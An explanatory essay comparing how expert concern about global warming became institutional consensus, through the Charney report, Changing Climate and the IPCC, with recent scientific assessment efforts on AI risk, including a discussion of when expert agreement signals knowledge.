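# From Individual Warnings to Institutional Consensus: Climate Science since 1979 and Artificial Intelligence

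## What separates a warning, an assessment and a consensus

Scientists have told governments to expect serious harm from both global warming and artificial intelligence (AI). Between 1979 and the early 2000s, expert concern about warming moved from small panels and individual testimony to reports that governments approve line by line and joint statements by national academies of science. In 2023, AI researchers and company heads began to sign public statements about catastrophic risk. Governments have since commissioned an international report on AI safety, and the United Nations has created a scientific panel. Some people who want better scientific advice on AI take the climate history as their model, particularly the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), created in 1988. Whether AI is now at an early point on the same path depends partly on what one counts as a step.

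### Terms

A warning is a public statement by one or more experts, in their own names, that a danger exists. James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, gave one in June 1988 when he told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun.

A signed statement is a fixed text to which people add their names. It comes with no procedure for weighing evidence, and someone who partly agrees can only sign or decline. In May 2023, for example, AI researchers and executives signed a single sentence saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

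An assessment is a commissioned review in which chosen experts judge the available evidence on stated questions and report how confident they are. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences carried out one on carbon dioxide and climate at the request of President Carter's Executive Office, according to the document archive Climate Files. Historians sometimes use the word more broadly. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme's volume on the IPCC, adopts a definition that includes any attempt to review expert knowledge on a problem, judge the evidence and offer findings relevant to a solution. By that definition, assessments go back to the nineteenth century, when vaccination was a common subject.

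Scientific consensus is general agreement, based on accumulated evidence, among the experts in a field. This is close to the definition in Rishi Bommasani's *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). For example, there is a scientific consensus that HIV causes AIDS, although a few scientists still deny it.

Institutional consensus is agreement on a finding that standing bodies, such as academies or assessment panels, have adopted through their own procedures. *A Hyperlinked History of Climate Change Science*, by the historian Spencer Weart (2007), reports that the IPCC had reached it on global warming by 2001, with wording so cautious that hardly any expert dissented. Institutional consensus does not always match agreement among experts, who may agree on something no institution has been asked about, or disagree in private while their institution publishes a united text.

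"Intergovernmental" also has a narrower meaning than "international". An international assessment brings together scientists from several countries, while the members of an intergovernmental body are states. *Origin and Design* points out that states therefore nominate the scientists, so scientific merit is not necessarily the main criterion.

### Generating evidence, synthesising it and forming consensus

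Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, distinguishes three jobs that scientists do for policymakers. Generating evidence means producing new information, for example through experiments and evaluations of AI systems, company reports or journalism. Synthesising evidence means gathering what exists, judging its strength and presenting it in a form that officials can use. Forming consensus means bringing a field's experts to a common position where they can reach one, and stating openly where they cannot.

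Bommasani finds that AI is uneven in evidence, synthesis and consensus formation. Researchers produce a great deal of evidence, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. Yet basic facts, such as what people use the large AI models for, remain obscure. The International AI Safety Report provides synthesis. Its writing group of 96 experts included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. Bommasani considers it the best synthesis available, but he does not count it as a consensus process because its stated purpose is to review evidence and identify agreement that already exists. He finds no established mechanism for forming consensus on AI policy and proposes that NeurIPS fill the gap. He wrote before the United Nations set up its panel.

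Bommasani models the missing process on the IPCC. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors by expertise while balancing region, gender and discipline. The authors then meet repeatedly and argue until they agree, without voting. Where they can't agree, they use fixed terms tied to ranges of probability, and they may set out rival interpretations. Bommasani thinks any such process should be legitimate, meaning that the participants are scientists and that scientists can easily take part, and credible, meaning that it rests on evidence and is free of outside pressure.

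Warning, assessing and forming a consensus are separate tasks, but a single body can perform two of them. An IPCC report is an assessment, and writing it is also how the IPCC forms a consensus. Some philosophers doubt that forming a consensus adds much. Miriam Solomon studied the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health and concluded that they usually came either too early, when the evidence was thin, or too late, when it was already clear and a joint statement was redundant. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel answer that policymakers ask questions that ordinary research never addresses, and that a panel can give reasoned answers to them. Boaz Miller reviews both positions in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel's reply seems right for climate and AI, because governments want to know how large a risk is and how sure the experts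 are, and few research papers are written to answer those questions.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Experts have agreed on false things before. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Miller argues that a person who cannot check a claim can soundly infer its truth from expert agreement when knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. Establishing this requires ruling out three other explanations.

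Miller gives three explanations for expert agreement other than shared knowledge. The experts may be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time off a broken watch. Misleading evidence or a shared bias may keep them wrong with little chance of noticing, which he calls epistemic misfortune. Or they may have agreed for reasons unconnected with the truth. Miller's example of this third case is a 1956 National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation. The geneticists who drafted it presented a united front, although their estimates of the danger differed more than a thousandfold. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty. The report was an official finding of a national academy, so an institution's endorsement does not by itself show that a consensus rests on knowledge.

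Miller proposes three conditions which together make knowledge the likeliest explanation. Each is a matter of degree.

Miller's condition of *shared standards*, which he calls social calibration, requires experts to mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same rules of evidence. The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo produced a consensus document, but on one account delegates could all accept it because phrases such as "family planning" stayed open to interpretation. Steve Fuller, whom Miller discusses, similarly contrasts consensus with opinion surveys, where people may give the same answer for unrelated reasons and a change of wording can alter the result. Miller does not require experts to agree on every underlying question. Physicists who interpret quantum mechanics in incompatible ways still use the same mathematics, and their consensus is limited to that mathematics.

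A consensus should rest on varied lines of evidence, with different methods appearing to point to the same conclusion and no contrary evidence that the group has ignored or suppressed. The history of stomach ulcers suggests that a large and mixed group of experts is not assurance enough, because its members' biases may not cancel out. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers. An influential 1954 paper had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from lasting treatment with antacids than they would have from one course of antibiotics. These influences were independent, but all favoured the acid theory. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself in order to overturn the consensus; he and Robin Warren won the 2005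 Nobel Prize for their work.

Miller requires the experts who agree to be socially diverse, with different employers, sources of money and backgrounds. Suppose that studies of several kinds all found passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies had funded every one. The evidence would look varied and consistent, but the funding would explain the agreement better than knowledge would. This condition matters for AI because many of the experts work for companies that sell the technology. Bommasani lists NeurIPS's dependence on industry funding as a concern, though he believes the conference can manage it.

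A consensus does not require unanimity. If each of 100 experts has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a claim, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 accept it is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent, while the chance that more than 90 accept it is about 97 per cent. Any large field is likely to have a few dissenters, whether or not the majority is right.

Jacob Stegenga objects to the diversity condition. He would judge a consensus by whether the experts included all the evidence, whether they assessed it on several criteria, and whether their procedure limited how far personal interpretation could vary. He grants that diversity tends to help with the first two, but argues that it is not necessary in principle and that too much of it makes the third harder to achieve. A 2006 Canadian conference on how influenza spreads shows that adding a profession can even narrow the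 evidence. Some of the infectious-disease physicians there found only randomised trials convincing and dismissed other kinds of study. Miller replies that rigorous methods still leave room for judgement, and that only people with different starting points will check one another's judgements. Stegenga's criteria are probably more useful to somebody designing a panel. Miller's condition is hard for an outsider to give up, because she can find out who employs the experts far more easily than she can audit their reasoning.

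### Questions for comparing the cases

These arguments suggest what to ask of any warning, report or statement, on climate or on AI:

- Who asked for the finding?
- Who chose the authors?
- What exactly did they claim?
- On what evidence?
- Who reviewed it?
- How did the authors record dissent?
- Who endorsed the result?

The question about the exact claim guards against the kind of agreement seen in Cairo, and the question about dissent guards against a repeat of 1956. The questions about who asked for the work and who chose the authors are relevant to diversity and outside pressure. Endorsement comes last because it means little until the other questions are answered.

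### Carbon dioxide research before 1979

In 1896, the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius published the idea that people would raise the planet's temperature by burning coal, which adds carbon dioxide to the air. Other scientists thought they had good reasons to reject it. In the 1930s, when records showed that the United States and the North Atlantic had warmed, only the amateur G. S. Callendar insisted on the greenhouse explanation. Weart adds that hardly anyone would have minded if the warming continued.

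The US military had Cold War reasons to study weather and oceans, and its money changed the research in the 1950s. New calculations showed that carbon dioxide could build up in the atmosphere after all. In 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess wrote that human beings were carrying out a "large scale geophysical experiment". By then Charles Keeling had worked out how to measure carbon dioxide in the air accurately, and by 1961 his measurements showed the level rising year by year.

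Warnings and official reports came within a few years of each other. In 1963 the Conservation Foundation, a private body in New York, suggested in a report that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the world by 4°C, melt glaciers and flood coastlines. David Appell reproduces Weart's summary of the report in *Some Early and Important Work on Climate Science*. In a July 1965 memo, Donald Hornig, President Johnson's science adviser, wrote that a large pollution study was under way and that one of its subpanels would examine the greenhouse effect. DeSmog (2024) describes the memo and the meeting planned for that August at Woods Hole, Massachusetts.

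The result was a 22-page appendix to the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965). Revelle chaired the subpanel and Keeling was one of its five members, so the people who had done the research also wrote the official account of it. They reused the 1957 image of an unwitting geophysical experiment. The appendix covers the rise in carbon dioxide, its probable future level and its possible effects on climate, including the melting of the Antarctic ice cap. Johnson's endorsement consisted of releasing the whole report and asking his departments to consider its recommendations. Carbon dioxide was the subject of one of eleven subpanels, alongside topics such as solid wastes and combined sewers, and Johnson's covering letter does not mention carbon dioxide.

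A 1967 calculation suggested warming of a few degrees within a century. The groups that reviewed the question in those years asked for more research and, in Weart's account, saw no need for policy changes. The outlook was less clear in the early 1970s, because temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere had been falling since the 1940s and some scientists thought that dust and smog might cool the planet. According to a timeline from the American Institute of Physics, scientific opinion converged in 1977 on warming as the main climate risk of the next century. That year a National Academy of Sciences panel, again chaired by Revelle, published *Energy and Climate*, a study of the long-term effects of burning fossil fuels. An expert report for the World Meteorological Organization, an intergovernmental body, reaffirmed the general expectation of greenhouse warming, and the organisation decided to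 convene a World Climate Conference in 1979.

Public warnings and official reports therefore coexisted for more than a decade before the period of climate history that people usually compare with AI. Climate science did not move from an early stage of signed letters to a later stage of expert panels.

### Main events

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius links coal burning to a warmer planet | Research |
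| 1957 | Revelle and Suess describe a geophysical experiment | Research |
| 1963 | Conservation Foundation report | Warning |
| 1965 | Report to President Johnson | Assessment |
| 1977 | *Energy and Climate*; World Meteorological Organization report | Assessments |
| 1979 | Academy report on carbon dioxide and climate (the Charney report) | Assessment |
| 1983 | Academy report *Changing Climate* | Assessment |
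| 1985 | Villach conference of climate scientists | Assessment |
| June 1988 | Hansen testifies to the US Senate | Warning |
| Late 1988 | The IPCC begins work | New institution |
| 1990, 1995, 2001 | First three IPCC reports | Assessments, institutional consensus |
| 2001 onwards | National academies issue joint statements on climate | Institutional consensus |
| March 2023 | Open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems | Signed statement |
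| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI | Signed statement |
| November 2023 | Governments at the UK AI Safety Summit commission an international report | Request for an assessment |
| 2025 | First full International AI Safety Report | Assessment |
| August 2025 | United Nations General Assembly creates a scientific panel on AI | New institution |
| October 2025 | Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence | Signed statement |
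| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report | Assessment |

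## The US National Academy of Sciences reports of 1979 and 1983

In July 1979 President Carter proposed an $88 billion programme to make liquid fuel from coal and shale oil, which would reduce US reliance on Middle Eastern oil. Some scientists objected because synthetic fuels add more carbon dioxide to the air than the mix of fossil fuels the country was then burning. Their objections led to two reports from the National Academy of Sciences. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979) estimated how far the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It is usually called the Charney report after its chairman, the meteorologist Jule Charney. Later assessments have narrowed its estimate but not overturned it. The second report, *Changing Climate* (1983), covered far more topics, and writers on the period disagree about whether its chairman played down the danger.

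### The JASON study and the request to the academy

The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald was one of the objectors. He belonged to JASON, a select group of scientists who met every year, usually to work on defence. In 1977 some of its members began to study climate out of interest, without a sponsor. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) reports that their model gave a global warming of 2 to 3°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, with 10°C at the poles and 0.7°C at the equator. Climate specialists thought the model too simple, and the group itself wrote that the uncertainties were too great to justify "far-reaching actions" against carbon dioxide.

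In 1979, the same year he was lead author of a more cautious assessment, MacDonald warned under his own name in the *Washington Post* that subsidising synthetic fuels would be a mistake. His article caught the attention of Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who had recently heard about the problem from the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt. Ribicoff asked the academy's president, Philip Handler, for guidance. The matter seemed urgent, so R. M. White, chairman of the academy's National Research Council, went straight to Charney. Charney's preface attributes the request to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, though Ribicoff and the director may well both have asked.

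### One question in five days

The panel had nine members. Charney and Carl Wunsch worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Akio Arakawa at the University of California, Los Angeles, D. James Baker at the University of Washington, Richard Goody at Harvard and Henry Stommel at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. Robert Dickinson and Cecil Leith came from the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Bert Bolin, of the University of Stockholm, later became the first chairman of the IPCC. The panel met at the academy's summer centre in Woods Hole from 23 to 27 July 1979, and some members consulted further in the following weeks.

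The White House wanted an independent judgement on earlier studies of carbon dioxide and on how certain their results were. Verner Suomi, chairman of the academy's Climate Research Board, explained in the foreword that a full answer would require forecasting how much fuel people would burn, how many trees they would cut, where the carbon would go and how a future society would cope. The panel instead asked only how well scientists could project the climate if carbon dioxide were certain to rise on a known schedule.

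This left out most of what depended on human choices, which the members did not feel competent to predict. Their short chapter on carbon shows how much the date at which carbon dioxide would double depended on those choices. If fossil fuel use kept growing by 4 per cent a year, the doubling would come by about 2030. Growth of 2 per cent would delay it by 15 to 20 years, and constant use would delay it until well into the twenty-second century.

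Suomi had looked for members outside the Climate Research Board, hoping to find "unbiased viewpoints", although Charney sat on the board. The panel also partly separated the scientists who judged the evidence from those who produced it. Syukuro Manabe, at a federal laboratory in Princeton, and James Hansen, at NASA, led the groups whose climate models mattered most to the panel's conclusions, but they supplied results and did not sign the report. In 1965, by contrast, Revelle and Keeling had written the official review of their own field.

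### From extra heating to degrees

Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation that the Earth would otherwise lose to space. If its concentration doubled and nothing else changed, the lower atmosphere, land and oceans would gain about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Charney and colleagues were confident that this figure was accurate to within 25 per cent. Several methods of calculation gave the same result, and researchers had tested these methods against laboratory measurements and, indirectly, against satellite data. The JASON group had calculated 6 to 8 watts per square metre with a cruder method, which Charney's panel considered too large by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

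A planet that gains heat warms until it sheds as much as it receives. If ΔQ is the extra heating, ΔT the warming, and λ the additional heat that escapes for each degree of warming, then at balance:

ΔT = ΔQ / λ

For a perfect radiator, λ equals 4σT³, where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 255 kelvin, roughly the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space, λ is 3.8 watts per square metre per degree, or about 4. Dividing the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre, by λ gives a warming of about 1°C if nothing but temperature changes.

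Warming also causes changes that alter the heat balance in turn, called feedbacks. The panel considered water vapour the most important. Warmer air holds more moisture, which absorbs infrared radiation more powerfully than carbon dioxide does. If relative humidity stays constant, the added moisture traps about 2 of the 4 watts that would otherwise have escaped for each degree of warming. That halves λ and doubles the warming to 2°C. The first degree brings another half degree, which brings a quarter, and so on, until the total approaches 2°C.

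Melting snow and ice cause a smaller feedback by uncovering darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. The panel's likely value for this effect lowered λ by another 0.3, to 1.7 ± 0.8.

| What the calculation includes | λ (watts per square metre per degree) | Warming for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 4 | 1°C |
| Water vapour | 2 | 2°C |
| Water vapour, snow and ice: likely value | 1.7 | 2.4°C |
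| The same, with λ at its highest | 2.5 | 1.6°C |
| The same, with λ at its lowest | 0.9 | about 4.5°C |

The uncertainty in λ is the same in both directions, but lowering λ by 0.8 adds about 2°C to the likely warming, while raising it by 0.8 subtracts only about 0.8°C. A large warming is therefore harder to rule out than a small one.

Clouds were the main weakness in the climate models. Low clouds mainly reflect sunlight and cool the planet, while the panel thought high clouds probably warm it by trapping infrared radiation. If cloud at every level increased by 1 per cent, the Earth would absorb 0.9 watts less sunlight per square metre and lose 0.5 watts less heat, a net cooling of 0.4 watts. But nobody knew whether warming would increase or decrease cloud cover, or at what height. Individual clouds were too small for the models to represent, so modellers estimated cloud cover from average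 conditions over areas hundreds of kilometres wide. They could adjust those estimates until the model matched the present climate, but the panel warned that this did not guarantee that the model would respond correctly to more carbon dioxide.

### Five model runs and a range

The simple calculations treat the Earth as a single column of air. For the final estimate the panel relied mainly on general circulation models, which divide the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and compute winds, heat and moisture across it. Manabe's group provided three predictions, which the panel labelled M1, M2 and M3, and Hansen's group provided two, which it labelled H1 and H2.

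| Prediction | Area modelled | Ocean | Seasons | Cloud feedbacks | Average warming for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Idealised part of one hemisphere | Stores no heat | No | No | About 3°C |
| M2 | Idealised part of one hemisphere | Stores no heat | No | Yes | About 3°C |
| M3 | Globe | Surface layer stores heat | Yes | No | About 2°C |
| H1 | Globe | Surface layer stores heat | Yes | Yes | 3.5°C |
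| H2 | Globe | Stores no heat | No | Yes | 3.9°C |

M3 had been run only with four times as much carbon dioxide, so the panel halved its result. The panel also looked at a British Meteorological Office model but left it out of the comparison, because its builders had fixed the sea surface temperature in advance and the panel wanted to know how much the surface would warm.

The two groups had built their models independently, which gives their agreement more weight. The evidence was also very new. Only M1 of the five predictions was already in print. M2 came from a manuscript and H1 from a research proposal, and the panel learned of M3 and H2 through personal communication. Commercial or political motives seem unlikely to explain the agreement, at least in Manabe's case. The National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science* (2025) quotes his remark, on receiving the Nobel Prize,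 that he had done the experiments "out of pure scientific curiosity".

The panel derived a range from the five results by judging in which direction each model was likely to be wrong. In Hansen's model, rising moist air did not mix with the drier air around it and so climbed too high. This put too much water vapour and cloud in the upper atmosphere, which exaggerated the warming. When Hansen used Manabe's treatment of rising air in a version of his own model, the excess fell appreciably. Manabe's model probably had the opposite fault. H1 also had snow and ice extending too far towards the equator, which overstated the snow and ice feedback, while M1 and M2 kept them too close to the poles. The panel therefore treated Manabe's results as a lower bound and Hansen's as an upper bound.

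The 1979 report took a warming of 2°C for doubled CO2 from Manabe's series of models and 3.5°C from Hansen's. The higher figure was the result of H1, which the panel thought more realistic than H2. The panel then extended the range by only 0.5°C at the bottom, because it had found no evidence of a strong cooling feedback, and by 1°C at the top, because high clouds were more uncertain and could add to the warming. The result was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with the most probable value near 3°C. The summary stated it as 3°C with "a probable error of ±1.5°C".

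The report's fourth chapter gives a physical reason for each bound of the 1.5 to 4.5°C range, and a different reason for each margin added to the modellers' results. A simple calculation in an earlier chapter had produced almost the same range, 1.6 to 4.5°C, with a lower likely value of 2.4°C. This was not a fully independent check, since both approaches shared much of their physics. In later recollections of the meeting, the panel simply added a margin to the modellers' results. That is partly true, and the panel called the bounds "at best informed guesses". The account is easy to believe because taking half a degree from 2°C and adding half a degree to a round 4°C gives the same range. A weakness of the range is that the panel never said how likely it thought the true value was to lie inside it.

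### The search for a cancelling effect and the ocean delay

Charney's panel spent much of its effort trying to disprove the predicted warming. The members examined every cooling feedback they knew of, such as an increase in low cloud, and concluded that these could reduce the warming but did not seem strong enough to offset the effect of water vapour. They also looked for overlooked or underestimated processes that might make the warming negligible or reverse it. They reported finding none, but added that one could never be sure that none existed.

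By the panel's figures, a cancelling effect would have to raise λ to 8 to hold the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to half a degree. That is twice the value for a planet without feedbacks and nearly five times the panel's likely value. For clouds alone to offset the full 4 watts per square metre, cover at every level would have to increase by about 10 per cent, assuming their effect grew in proportion to cover.

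The panel did find that the ocean would delay the warming. Modellers usually assumed that only the top 70 metres or so of the ocean exchanged heat quickly with the air, in which case surface temperatures would catch up with the rise in carbon dioxide in about a decade. But some of the water below that layer takes up heat too. Winds drive surface water together in the circular currents of the subtropics and push it down at about 10 to 20 centimetres a day, over more than half the area of the oceans. Over a few decades, this gives the ocean nearly ten times the surface layer's capacity to absorb heat, and the panel thought it could postpone the full warming by several decades.

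The delay postpones warming without reducing it, so thermometers at any given time record less warming than the carbon dioxide already in the air will cause. The panel wrote that people might have no warning until an appreciable change in climate was inevitable. Suomi told policymakers in the foreword, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." The sentence is his rather than the panel's, and it does not recommend a policy. Nierenberg and colleagues object to later readers who have treated it as a call to action.

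The panel was much less confident about particular places, and did not consider any of the models reliable for predicting the regional changes that farmers and water authorities would need to know about. All five predictions had the greatest warming near the poles, between 4 and 8°C, but two models with similar averages could produce quite different monsoons and rainfall.

According to the American Institute of Physics, *Science* magazine summed up the Charney report's findings as "Gloomsday Predictions Have No Fault", and the *New York Times* covered them on an inside page. The report's estimate, which became the most durable in climate science, was the judgement of nine people working under the auspices of the academy's Climate Research Board. In October 1979 the board's members complained that people were treating the report as the board's formal position, despite a disclaimer from Handler,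 and criticised the "hurried and irregular procedures" behind it.

### How the estimate has fared

Charney's panel estimated what scientists now call equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average surface temperature if carbon dioxide in the air doubles and the climate settles. The estimate doesn't specify when the doubling will happen or how long the oceans will take to warm in response, so it is not a forecast for any date.

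According to the National Academies, when the panel met, temperature records going back to the 1880s showed no definite trend and hardly anyone had checked the models against observations. The following decades therefore tested the panel's estimate. *Forty years ago, scientists predicted climate change* (Monash Lens, 2019) compared it with what had happened since. Carbon dioxide had risen by about 21 per cent and the average surface temperature by about 0.66°C. Equal percentage rises in carbon dioxide cause roughly equal heating, so on a logarithmic scale 21 per cent is about 0.275 of a doubling. Dividing 0.66 by 0.275 gives 2.4°C for a full doubling; Monash Lens gives about 2.5°C.

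That is close to the panel's 3°C, but the comparison is rough. The oceans had not finished warming in response by 2019, so the calculation understates the eventual warming. Other greenhouse gases had added to the warming, and particles from air pollution had offset some of it. The record does rule out an unknown process that cancels the effect of carbon dioxide, which the panel had searched for and not found.

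The IPCC's 2021 assessment again gave 3°C as the best estimate. Its likely range was 2.5 to 4°C, where "likely" means a probability of at least two in three, and its very likely range was 2 to 5°C. The assessment drew on the physics of individual feedbacks, measured warming and evidence about ancient climates, while the 1979 panel had relied largely on two families of models. More than forty years of research halved the width of the range, hardly moved its centre, and gave it a stated probability, which it had lacked in 1979.

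### From the Charney report to *Changing Climate*

The White House science office asked for a broader study in October 1979, before its staff had examined the Charney report. Congress also wanted to know how warming would affect the economy and society. In spring 1980 a small academy panel under Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, gave a first answer. The panel said that carbon dioxide would raise "exceedingly difficult and divisive" questions for all nations and that too little was known to settle most of them, but it believed that "we can learn faster than the problem can develop".

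Schelling's panel and Suomi worked from the same physics but reached different conclusions about waiting. Suomi thought the ocean delay made waiting dangerous, because persuasive evidence might come only after the damage had become unavoidable. Schelling's panel expected knowledge and better options to come before then. Who was right depended less on climate sensitivity than on how fast emissions would grow, how quickly research would advance and how hard it would be to change course later. The 1979 panel had not tried to answer those last three questions.

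In April 1980 the White House science adviser, Frank Press, read a draft report on carbon dioxide from the government's Council on Environmental Quality. He objected that it was a disservice to alarm people about such "speculative and uncertain" hazards while the country was struggling with energy problems and inflation. In June Congress passed the Energy Security Act, which created a corporation to promote synthetic fuels. To satisfy Ribicoff and others, Congress also used the act to require the academy to study, within three years, the effects of carbon dioxide on climate, the economy and society.

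The Climate Research Board chose William Nierenberg to lead the Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee. He was a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and had co-written the JASON study. The other members included Revelle, Schelling, the economist William Nordhaus, the climate modeller Joseph Smagorinsky and George Woodwell, an ecologist who had campaigned against synthetic fuels. Lack of money stopped most of the work for almost a year, but Smagorinsky's group continued and published a follow-up to the Charney report in 1982. Most of that follow-up became the chapter on models in *Changing Climate*.

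The report appeared in October 1983 and ran to nearly 500 pages. It kept the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, but several chapters made the problem look slower or milder than earlier work had:

- Nordhaus and his co-author Gary Yohe expected carbon dioxide to reach 600 parts per million, nominally a doubling, around 2070. Constant growth in fuel use at 4.3 per cent a year would have brought this about by 2035.
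- Revelle expected the sea to rise by about 70 centimetres in a century, where earlier studies had given 144 to 217. He thought that a much faster rise was possible in later centuries because of events in Antarctica.
- Paul Waggoner foresaw no harm to American farming in the near future, apart from a possible shortage of water for irrigation.
- Gunter Weller's group did not believe that the temperature record yet confirmed any warming due to carbon dioxide.

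Nordhaus and Yohe also changed the method of forecasting emissions, which had usually been to project a single growth rate. They assigned low, medium and high values to population growth, economic growth, the ease of replacing fossil fuels and other factors, ran many combinations and calculated the probability of each outcome. They argued in their chapter for the National Academy of Sciences that a single best guess limits the policymaker's options, while a set of possible paths without probabilities leads to "endless arguments about which path should be taken most seriously".

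Weller's group also used the temperature record to estimate climate sensitivity. The estimate depended on the preindustrial concentration of carbon dioxide. If it was 300 parts per million, the rise to the 334 measured in 1979 was only about 15 per cent of a doubling on the logarithmic scale, and the observed warming was compatible with a high sensitivity. If it was 265, the lowest estimate that committee member Leonard Machta considered, the rise was about a third of a doubling. The same warming would then have come from about twice the forcing, so the sensitivity would have to be below about 3°C. On this basis the committee wrote that the lower part of the range was more probable.

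The committee's members disagreed about how much carbon clearing forests released. Woodwell believed it was 1.8 to 4.7 billion tonnes a year. Machta and others thought this too high and suspected that plants might be absorbing more carbon than they gave off. The committee compromised on about 2 billion tonnes. Later work found that plants and soils had been a net sink in the 1980s, so even the compromise had the wrong sign. William Nierenberg acknowledged the dispute over the carbon cycle in the preface. He explained that individual authors were responsible for the details of their own chapters and that the whole committee endorsed only the ninety-page synthesis at the front.

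The synthesis called for more research, including research on alternative fuels, and for no immediate change in energy policy. It suggested that controlling greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide might be an easier first step. William Nierenberg described the mood as "concern, but not panic". But the committee also wrote that it was "deeply concerned" by changes of this size, and that people might get into trouble in ways they had barely imagined.

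### The Environmental Protection Agency's report

Two days before *Changing Climate* came out, the US Environmental Protection Agency released *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?* by Stephen Seidel and Dale Keyes. Historians have described the two reports as agreeing on the science and differing in their level of alarm. Nierenberg and colleagues disagree, arguing that the agency's scientific conclusions were very different from those of *Changing Climate* but its policy conclusions were "essentially the same".

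| Subject | *Changing Climate* | Environmental Protection Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide doubles | Around 2070 | By 2060 |
| Warming | 1.5 to 4.5°C for a doubling, lower part more probable | 2°C by about 2040, over 5°C by 2100 |
| Sea level | About 70 cm higher in 100 years | 48 to 380 cm higher by 2100 |
| Energy policy | No immediate change; more research | Only a ban on coal and shale oil would work, and it is not feasible; more research, especially on adapting |

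The figures support only part of this. The agency's forecasts were clearly higher, partly because it assumed a more sensitive climate, but the two sets of projections overlapped. Their dates for a doubling are ten years apart, and the academy's estimate of 70 centimetres for sea-level rise falls within the agency's range.

The two reports were closer on policy than their difference in tone suggests. Seidel and Keyes calculated that banning coal and shale oil from 2000 would lower the eventual warming from 5°C to 3.5°C. They judged the ban economically and politically impossible, and recommended faster research on living in a warmer climate. A reduction of 1.5°C is not small, but their pessimism about delaying the warming came from their judgement of what voters and industries would accept, while the committee's came from the belief that there was time to develop better choices.

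Smagorinsky accused the Environmental Protection Agency of being "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers", and the Reagan administration cited the academy's report, *Changing Climate*, to dismiss the agency's more worrying assessment as exaggerated. However, neither report had recommended an early cut in fossil fuels.

### Did the chairman play down the danger?

In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* that *Changing Climate* had challenged an emerging consensus. As Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues summarize their argument, scientists were coming to agree by 1980 that governments should limit carbon dioxide, but William Nierenberg, the committee's chairman, thought that people would adapt without much difficulty. According to this argument, he wrote a synthesis that followed the committee's two economists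 and muted the concerns of its physical scientists, partly because of his conservative politics and ties to Reagan. If this is right, the 1983 report resembles the radiation report of 1956, in which the academy's geneticists presented a united view and concealed their differences.

Nicolas Nierenberg and his co-authors replied in 2010. He works at the Nierenberg Foundation and has a stake in the dispute, but the reply draws on minutes, letters and reviews in the Scripps archives that others can check.

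The case against an early consensus for action is strong. The JASON scientists had advised against far-reaching measures, and Charney's panel had not discussed policy. An international meeting of scientists at Villach, Austria, had called a plan to control carbon dioxide premature. The academy came closest to calling for action in 1977, when the *Overview and Recommendations* for *Energy and Climate* said that reversing the growth in fossil fuel use might become necessary if further work substantiated the danger. MacDonald and Woodwell went further, but as individuals. By 1980 many scientists agreed that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but there was no comparable agreement about what to do.

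The dates count against the political explanation. The board chose William Nierenberg to lead its work on carbon dioxide in October 1979, a year before Reagan's election, and made him chairman of the full committee in September 1980, while Carter was president and Democrats controlled Congress. Nierenberg brought in economists because Congress had asked about economic and social effects, not to change the subject, and Schelling had just led the academy's panel on those effects.

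According to John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, staff member Jesse Ausubel wrote the synthesis and William Nierenberg, the chairman, edited it. Its statement about lower sensitivity corresponds to the finding by Weller's group, although Oreskes and her co-authors say that Nierenberg inserted it without evidence. The synthesis also gives a full page to the West Antarctic ice sheet, although they say that it left out Revelle's fears on the subject. A workshop that Revelle chaired had concluded that the ice was very unlikely to disappear in less than 200 years.

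The reply is less convincing about emphasis. A chairman's outlook could influence the synthesis even if, as the reply argues, the chapters could hardly conflict because each dealt with a separate topic. Whoever writes a synthesis still has to decide how much weight to give sea level against, say, farmers' ability to adapt. The reply also points out that the first thirteen of the executive summary's twenty-one paragraphs are purely scientific, but that doesn't establish what a reader will take from the other eight.

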